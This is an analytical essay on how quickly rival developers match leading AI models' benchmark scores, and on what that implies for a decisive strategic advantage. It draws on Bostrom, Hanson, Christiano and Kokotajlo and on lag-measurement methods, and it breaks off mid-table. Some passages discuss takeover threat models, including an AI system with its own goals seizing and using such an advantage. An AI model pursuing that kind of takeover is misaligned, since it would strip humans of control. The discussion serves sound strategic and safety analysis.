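# How quickly followers match leading AI models, and what this says about decisive strategic advantage

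## The question and the argument from short leads

When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released its AI model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on a public leaderboard. Opus 4.8 had been the flagship model of the American company Anthropic until June. The day after the release, Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

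Test rankings bear on world power only because some people expect AI to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within a fairly short period, called takeoff. A company or country that went through takeoff well ahead of everyone else might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). Since 2023, other developers have repeatedly matched the leading models' test scores within months. Some writers conclude that nobody will pull far enough ahead to dominate the rest, while others accept the same record but think we can learn little from it about takeoff.

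### Models, scores and compute

The AI models discussed here are the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts step by step during training until the model gives good answers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. For example, the research group Epoch AI built a test of visual and spatial reasoning from 60 photographs of furniture assembly. Scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

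Some scores come from votes instead. Arena, the company whose ranking put K3 above Opus 4.8, has people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, then ranks the models by people's preferences. In its test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Other evaluators combine many benchmarks into one measure, since any single test covers so little. These include Epoch AI, with its Epoch Capabilities Index, and the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

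A developer matches a model by reaching the same level on the same measure. The months between the first developer reaching that level and the second doing so are the second's lag, or the first's lead time. It matters which model a newcomer has matched. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, noted that in Moonshot's own published benchmarks K3 generally scored above Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 in June, so K3 had matched the frontier of a few weeks earlier.

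Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, or compute, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training takes time, and companies must pay for the chips and electricity. All else equal, more training compute gives smoothly better results, a regularity the field calls scaling laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the first to document it. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of some important set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

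Developers also need chips to test ideas before training a model and to run it for customers afterwards. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of AI development. American companies design the most capable chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China. For these reasons, arguments about who can catch up often focus on chips.

### Who leads and who follows

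The frontier is the highest level of capability publicly available at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. Three American companies mostly set the frontier: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Google, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three.

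A "leader" is the developer that first reaches some level of capability, and a "follower" is one that reaches it later. By this definition, the big three follow each other much of the time. A company can also lead in one field and follow in most others, as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does with one of the most capable video generators. Still, some companies are followers far more often than leaders, including Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia in the United States.

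China has many more of them. Four come up constantly:

- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Its R1 model upset stock markets around the world in January 2025.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI makes Kimi.
- Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models.

Gul counts dozens of others behind them with their own competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

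Many followers, especially in China, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes these from open-source models, because developers who release weights often withhold the training data and much of the code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. It also points out that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them. So when an open-weight model matches a leading model, the company that trained it and everyone else with enough chips to run it gain the capability. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private.

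The frontier moves so quickly that a follower that matches the leading models soon falls behind again. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and two other American companies, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

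### The argument in four premises

Writers who infer from close scores that no power will dominate seldom spell out every step. The reconstruction below includes some steps they leave unstated.

1. Since 2023, followers have matched the leaders' benchmark scores within months.
2. A follower that matches a leader's scores has matched its capability.
3. Leads during takeoff will be about as short as leads have been up to now.
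4. A lead of months is too short for the leader to gain dominance.

Therefore no single actor will come to dominate the rest.

Premise 1 is about timing. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026, while CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Testing the premise requires a sound way to convert scores into months, and then the full record since 2023. DeepSeek's matching of OpenAI's first reasoning model is a single case to examine closely.

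Premise 2 is the step from test scores to abilities. We can test it by checking whether models with equal scores on public benchmarks also do equally well on real work and on questions their developers have never seen.

Premise 3 assumes that the pattern of the past few years will continue into a period that may be quite different. Whether it holds depends on why followers have been so quick. This is partly because reaching a given level takes less compute once someone else has reached it, and partly because followers learn from the leaders, who might one day stop sharing that information. AI may also come to do much of the research that improves AI, which could lengthen or shorten leads.

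Premise 4 is about strategy, and people who agree on everything above can still disagree about it. Whether it holds depends first on what would count as dominance, and then on what a government, a company or an AI system could do with a few months' head start.

The conclusion doesn't specify whether the "single actor" is a company, a country, or an AI system pursuing its own goals. If five American companies are evenly matched, none of them dominates the other four, but the United States might still dominate the rest of the world. Whether short leads imply one dominant power or several therefore has to be answered separately for companies, countries, and AI systems.

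### Who holds it, and who does not

People made a version of this argument before there were any lags to measure. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for a slow takeoff on the grounds that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. Even this slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. If he is right, the first enormously capable AI will arrive in a world already full of systems nearly as good.

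The next year, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, set out the argument as he had heard it "on several occasions", often from people who cited Christiano. In his paraphrase, they call the older scenario associated with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one AI in one project improves itself until it can overpower everyone, very unrealistic. They say that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect something closer to the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects and with trade and theft spreading the results. They think the front-runner will always have rivals close behind it, who will form coalitions to offset its lead.

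That version bases premise 3 on the general history of technology rather than on benchmarks, and it supports premise 4 with a claim about coalitions that later writers mostly leave out.

In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", and companies kept leapfrogging one another, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid takeoff. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expects "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" because many factions have models of similar ability. Sacks allowed that the race was "highly dynamic" and could change. The economics blog Marginal Revolution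 reprinted his post in full as *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Axios, in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), took the main lesson to be that the fear of one model dominating all "now looks far-fetched".

Sacks was praising close competition among five American companies, which he welcomed as a guard against one company's dominance. But when a Chinese company released K3 eleven months later, he called it "concerning" and warned that heavy regulation is "how you lose the AI race", as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

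Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, applies the argument to countries. In his *2025 letter*, he writes that China is behind the United States in AI, "but not by years", and that if American labs reach superintelligence, Chinese labs are probably well placed to follow closely. Unless the advantage is "decisive immediately", he does not see why America would keep its monopoly, since it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. His condition restates premise 4. In the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business between the two countries, also questions the idea that whoever comes first wins for good.

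The idea he questions has been influential. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, after ChatGPT came out the view took hold in American policy circles that artificial general intelligence (AI about as able as people at all kinds of tasks) was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. The policy that followed was to slow China by restricting its supply of chips.

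Kokotajlo wrote out the argument in order to reject it. He assumed for the sake of discussion that takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and still gave a chance of 30% or more that one project would gain the ability to take over the world. He disputed premise 4, arguing that a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution would have been enough for world conquest, and that at the higher speed 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he proposed an improved version.

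Amodei mainly disagrees with premise 3. In January 2025 he granted that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. But he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips. If China could not get them, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

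Anthropic took the same position as a company in May 2026. It attributed how close Chinese models are to talented researchers, gaps in the chip controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if governments dealt with the gaps and the distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with the companies it wants to hold back. It also objects to the word "race", arguing that there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Wang makes the same objection but draws nearly the opposite lesson.

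Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, considers a narrower form of the problem. Sytsma models how a temporary first-mover lead in artificial general intelligence could turn into economic dominance, which need not involve conquest.

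## Decisive strategic advantage and why lead time matters to it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage, or DSA, as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" a project to achieve complete world domination. The other advantages can include money, weapons and allies. The definition concerns only what a project could do, so a project that could take over the world but does not still has a DSA.

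The size of the advantage needed depends on the rest of the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the dominant party has to be safe from attack afterwards. An AI system that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

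### Commercial leads, military edges and singletons

A company can lead its market by a wide margin without coming near a DSA. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) considers an AI program whose copies together do more valuable work than all of humanity. If the copies work for many different owners with different aims, they aren't a single actor, and nobody has gained a DSA. Grace thinks new technologies are usually spread among many owners in this way. The program's maker may get very rich by selling it, but every sale gives a customer some of the capability.

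A military edge comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage, though a rival can often offset it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that a country that falls behind in one or two military technologies, such as hypersonic missiles or stealth, can make up for it elsewhere. But he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to let those who have it completely dominate those who don't.

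Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that being much more powerful is enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He says the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, at most a few hundred people with Stone Age technology, have violently resisted every attempt at contact.

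The island is a weak example because, as Mateusz acknowledges, industrial countries have little to gain there. He also asks whether a country could impose its will at an "acceptable moral cost", which Bostrom's definition doesn't require. A state that didn't care about morality could have done far more in any of these places. Still, running a country takes much more than beating its army, and anyone hoping to dominate the world would need some way to control all of it.

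Bostrom separates having a DSA from forming what he calls a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify. Even a moral code could qualify if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it well enough. A singleton could therefore come about by agreement, without anyone gaining a DSA first.

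The holder of a DSA might also never form a singleton. Bostrom thinks the United States may have been able to achieve a decisive military advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons, but it didn't set up a world government. He gives several reasons people might hold back. A state won't normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. People also follow moral rules, worry about the costs of a takeover and have trouble coordinating. An AI system with its own goals might not be held back by any of these, so Bostrom thinks it would be more likely than a human group to use a DSA.

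### How long takeoff lasts, and how far behind the nearest rival is

Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the lag between the leader and its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts days or weeks and the rival is months behind, the leader will almost certainly finish before the rival starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none of them may ever have an overwhelming lead. If it lasts between a few months and a few years, either outcome is possible.

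To get an idea of typical lags, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
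| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

He concluded that strategically important technologies typically have lags of a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

Six cases are thin evidence, and the lags vary widely. Three are four months or less, and the other three are three years or more. The lags also depend on what counts as the same achievement. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb ends with the Soviet test of 1955, the country's first in which fusion supplied most of the power. Counting the 1953 Soviet test of a bomb with some fusion would cut the lag to under a year. The table also covers only the nearest rival. China didn't launch a person into space until 2003, 42 years after the first two countries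 did.

All six are large physical machines, and Bostrom suspected that mathematical inventions might be a closer match for AI because they need no new factories. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics discovered two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. Training a frontier model now takes huge numbers of chips, so the machines may be a better comparison than he expected.

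Bostrom notes that adding competitors shortens the expected lag very slowly. Suppose the projects' finishing dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. With two projects, the expected gap between first and second is about 14 months. With ten it is about six and a half months, and with a hundred it is still more than four. Bostrom also thought there would rarely be more than a handful of serious competitors.

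### What widens or narrows a lead

Followers can copy the leader's ideas, hire its staff or spy on it. Merely learning that something is possible can encourage them to build it themselves, and fear of falling behind can make them work harder. A government might also tax the leader, break it up or take it over.

But Bostrom warns against assuming that catching up gets easier as the gap grows. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist, who is sheltered from the wind when riding close behind someone else but loses that shelter by dropping too far back. A follower far behind might not understand the leader's latest advances, or might lack the technology those advances build on. The leader might also get better at keeping secrets, or sabotage its rivals.

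Switching to a better method also takes time, and Bostrom thinks a rival might need many months even if it could watch the leader closely. In Grace's reading group, the commenter Larks asked why someone with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, replied that the code might be suited to different computers from the follower's, and that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. Both obstacles sound temporary, but a delay of weeks could matter in a takeoff that lasts months.

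Bostrom also thinks an AI system would keep secrets more easily than a human organisation, because its parts needn't have interests of their own and rivals couldn't hire them away. But a thief could carry off the whole system on a portable drive.

A lead can also come to matter more without getting longer. Bostrom describes the speed of progress as the effort going into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. At first nearly all the effort comes from people, but past a point he calls the crossover, most of it comes from the AI itself, so each improvement speeds up the next.

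In one of his models, the system doubles in ability every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after it takes only seven and a half months, and in just under 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. If a follower takes the same path six months later, the leader is about 26% more capable than the follower before the crossover. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the follower is still exactly six months behind but has reached less than four times that level.

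Bostrom offers this model only as an illustration, and growth would slow as the system neared physical limits. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of the reading group, likewise treats his curve of AI progress as an example rather than a prediction. The calculation for the follower also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

### A six-month lag in three takeoffs

Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next, and each needs the same amount of time to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

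If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes about five and a half months before the follower starts. During those months, the leader can act while the follower still has roughly human-level AI or something slightly worse.

If takeoff lasts ten years and the follower is six months behind, the follower will be nine and a half years into it when the leader finishes. The two will have similar abilities at that point unless most of the progress comes right at the end.

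If takeoff lasts one year and the follower starts six months after the leader, the follower is halfway through when the leader finishes. The outcome then depends on how progress is distributed over the year. Bostrom supposes that a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader then finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover in month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a DSA and a chance to disable its competitors, even though both projects were in takeoff at the same time.

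The total length of takeoff matters less here than the time from the crossover to superintelligence. If that final stretch is shorter than the lag, the leader reaches superintelligence before the follower reaches the crossover, however long the earlier part took. A ten-year takeoff with a final stretch of three months would leave the follower as badly placed as in Bostrom's example. If the final stretch took two years and the lag was six months, both projects would be past the crossover for 18 months before the leader reached superintelligence.

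So the lags of four to eight months that evaluators reported in 2026 are not enough to tell whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Such a lag would be short if the final stretch took five years and very long if it took a month, and nobody has yet seen an AI system go through that stretch.

Reaching superintelligence first also isn't enough for a decisive strategic advantage unless the leader's AI is much more capable than its rivals'. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that there is no exact threshold of superintelligence that would make the United States supreme if it got there a week before China. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good, China would probably keep its power. But the paper also warns that a small early lead could grow quickly once one side had automated AI research.

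### Whether one project can pull away alone

The examples above treat each project as if it made progress on its own. Whether AI projects would really be so separate was a central issue in a long debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They argued on a blog in late 2008 and again on stage in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their word for a very sudden takeoff.)

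Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to take one project from roughly level with its competitors to more capable than the rest of the world combined. On this view, a small initial lead could be decisive because rivals would have little time to respond.

Hanson expected the leader to stay fairly close to everyone else. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought the AI revolution would resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which many people built on each other's inventions, from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway. He didn't deny that AI would make the economy grow faster. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him saying that the issue was "the relative rate of growth of one AI system" compared with everything around it.

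He starts from the idea that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which relies on many separate skills. A project would have to improve thousands of components to pull ahead in general ability, and the rest of the world would be improving them too. The project could sell its improvements, but then others could use them, and if it kept them secret, it would lose the income it needed to grow.

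Hanson compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to the idea of one blacksmith inventing industry. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it around in the town square. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

Some developments since then support Hanson's view that AI projects can share their gains. Yudkowsky had doubted that different AI systems could easily trade what they had learned. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of their predictions, finds that this has been fairly easy with neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. For example, developers can adapt a language model to handle images, or combine two versions of the same image generator by averaging their weights.

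But that helps a rival only if it can get the weights, and the leading companies keep theirs private. Hanson also wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which already looks far too slow.

Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that an intelligence explosion was very likely, but his view of the distance between competitors was closer to Hanson's. In a guest section of Grace's 2014 post, he argued that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or at least a country or wartime coalition. He thought a small group with better technology would still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology was good enough to make up for its size. The group would also usually want to sell or lease the technology, because technology is more useful when more people use it. Even in a war, Christiano expected countries to share technology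 with their allies until at most a handful of factions remained.

Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with a budget of $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive. His argument is therefore much less reassuring about a giant company than about a small one.

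A commenter called diegocaleiro objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world, because it might only need to overpower the most important armies, or it could steal what others made. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it steal theirs.

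He did see one way for a small group to gain a DSA without first outgrowing everyone else. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. But the change would have to be fast and take investors by surprise, or others would buy into AI research beforehand.

Christiano was more open to the idea that a country could gain a large lead. In a 2019 exchange about Kokotajlo's argument that a gradual takeoff could still produce a DSA, he agreed that a major power might get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily. He expected this to take less time as economic and technological progress sped up.

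## How a lead is measured in months

To test premise 1, that followers have matched the leaders' scores within months, we need a rule for counting the months. Take some level of capability, s, on whatever scale is in use. The follower's lag at that level is:

lag at s = follower's first date at s − leader's first date at s

If the leader first reached 60% on a test in January and the follower first reached 60% in July, the lag at 60% is six months, regardless of what either scored later. The leader and follower can also be groups, such as all closed models and all open-weight models. A group's date is when its first model reached 60%.

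Analysts normally use release dates, since outsiders seldom know when a company finished a model. But a release can come several weeks after the company's staff first have the model. Anthropic's staff had some version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01. The company launched it on 7 April, so any lag behind Mythos Preview is six weeks longer if we count from the February date.

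### Points and months

Subtracting one model's score from another's gives a gap in points. The same gap can correspond to a long or short time, depending on how fast the leader was improving.

A follower can be close to the frontier in score but many months behind in time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has 126.2. The next model to set a record was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, with 126.5. A follower that matched GPT-4 on the day Claude 3 Opus came out would have been 0.3 points behind the frontier but eleven and a half months behind GPT-4.

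Later that year the frontier moved much faster. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September and its o1 scored 142.7 in December. A follower that matched o1-mini on the day o1 came out would have trailed o1 by 6 points but by only three months.

If the leader improves at a steady rate, the lag is roughly the gap in points divided by the points gained per year. Epoch finds that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, and has risen by about 14 a year since. A gap of 3 points therefore meant a lag of six months at the old rate and means a lag of about two and a half months at the new one.

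Ho, Denain and colleagues did the same kind of conversion in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI. On their original scale, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. They concluded that the top companies were probably a few months apart.

### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. We can look up when each reached that level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Any figure for it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about future chips, talent and methods.

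When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated its backward-looking lag at about five months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Mythos Preview as the target, with an estimated ECI of 161. If the trend in Chinese models' scores continued, one of them would reach 161 around 7 March 2027. That is eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch, or under eight months after K3's release.

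The forecast is quite uncertain. Its 90% range runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, and even that assumes a score of 161, for which scaling01's own range is 158 to 166. Using Moonshot's trend instead of the trend for all Chinese models gives an earlier central date of December 2026.

A sudden jump by the leader doesn't change the backward-looking lag, because the follower is still where the leader was five months ago. The other lag grows, because the follower now has further to go to reach the leader's new level. Mythos Preview, for example, had no effect on scaling01's backward-looking figure because K3 was far below its level.

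The forward-looking lag matters more for decisive strategic advantage, because a leader that jumped ahead could use its lead only until someone else reached its new level. The backward-looking lag is a guide to that period only if the future resembles the past.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. If its questions are similarly difficult, it separates models well only when their ability is close to that difficulty. Using a wider range of difficulty covers more models but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. Analysts therefore have to combine tests to compare models over several years.

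Epoch does this with item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. If enough students have taken more than one of the exams, a computer can work out all the abilities and difficulties together.

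The ECI treats each AI model as a student and each whole benchmark as a question, and uses the model's average score in place of the chance of success. It also gives each benchmark a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same 10-point increase in ECI raises the WeirdML score by 20 percentage points and the ARC-AGI score by 47, so a gap in percentage points means little unless we know the test's slope.

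Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores. They used no data on release dates or compute, so the steady rise in capability they found over time doesn't come from an assumption that newer models are better.

Epoch AI's units are arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. It refits the whole scale as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. In October 2025 Epoch AI described a 7-point gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May 2026 scores those two models are less than 3 points apart. Calculations should therefore use a single version of the scores.

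A more basic weakness, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than the researchers' formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A follower might therefore match a leader overall while trailing it by many months in one field.

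Artificial Analysis uses a simpler index, a weighted average in which people decide how much each benchmark counts. scaling01 objects that 58% of the weight goes to short coding problems and agent tasks (in which a model carries out a job in several steps), and that the index doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is or how well it separates models. He still finds its rankings a good guide to everyday usefulness. The ECI also depends on human judgement, because Epoch decides which benchmarks to include.

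### Score thresholds

Even with a good scale, a follower's score rarely equals a leader's exactly, so analysts need a way to decide when the leader reached the follower's level. There are three common ways.

One method is to set thresholds on each benchmark, say at every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time from when the first leading model crosses it to when the first follower does. Averaging these lags across many thresholds and benchmarks doesn't require a common scale.

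This method works only if someone has tested the leader's first model good enough to cross a threshold and the first such model from a follower. Leaving out the follower's model makes the measured lag too long, and leaving out the leader's makes it too short.

Scores also vary a little by chance, so the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored slightly above its true ability. If testers run more leading models than followers, the leaders have more chances to cross early by luck, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

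If we sort lags by when the leader crossed each threshold, the recent ones will look short, because thresholds that no follower has crossed yet aren't in the data. Sorting by when the follower crossed avoids this, but the lags are then backward-looking, since each one measures how long ago the leader crossed.

### The nearest models above and below

Another way to measure the lag is to find the leading models that score just above and just below the follower. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps, and the follower's score usually falls between two steps. Counting from the release of the higher-scoring model gives a shorter lag than counting from the lower-scoring one, because the higher-scoring model came out later. If the leader's abilities grew steadily between the two releases, the true lag is between these figures.

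The definition of lag, taken literally, gives the shorter figure, because the model above was the first released model to reach the follower's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this rule to the Artificial Analysis index. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 beat every earlier one, and they lagged by 2.2 to 9.8 months.

The shortest lag is that of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the model that CAISI put about eight months behind. Under the same rule, switching to Epoch's September scores makes the lag almost four times as long, at eight and a half months, because the first closed model to reach V4 Pro's ECI was GPT-5 in August 2025.

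A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. Measuring only on release days, as yaroslavvb does, makes followers look closer than they are on an average day.

Government testers also compare models this way. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer tasks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, depending on the length of the task.

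### Trend lines

The remaining method is to fit a line to each side's scores over time and measure the gap in months between the lines at a given score. scaling01 prefers this method because it favours neither a shorter nor a longer estimate of the lag and can show whether the lag is growing.

On his trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot gains 13.8. Anthropic therefore takes 4.8 months to gain ten points and Moonshot takes 8.7, so Moonshot's lag grows by almost four months for every ten points. But this depends heavily on one model, Mythos Preview. Without it, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 points a year, and Moonshot's lag grows by only about two months for every ten points.

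A line can also smooth over real jumps and pauses. By 7 October 2025, the line that Epoch AI fitted to the leading models had reached 152.4, but the best model released so far, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.3. The line had passed that score almost two months earlier, so a follower at GPT-5 Pro's level would look that much further behind when measured against the line than against the model itself.

For Kimi K3, scaling01 used both the nearest models and trend lines, on both indexes.

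| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Lag from nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag from trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| If the trends continue | Chinese models take the lead in late 2027 | Chinese models never catch up |

The choice of index mattered more here than the choice of method, and it reversed the forecast. The ECI figures used scaling01's early estimate of K3's score, 155.5. Epoch later scored K3 at 157.3, which is still between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range based on the nearest models doesn't change.

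### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor, shows how much the estimated lead in months depends on uncertainty in the scores. The figures here come from the table Epoch AI published in May 2026, when K2.6 had the highest score of any open-weight model.

| Model | Released | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 146.9 to 157.7 |
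| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

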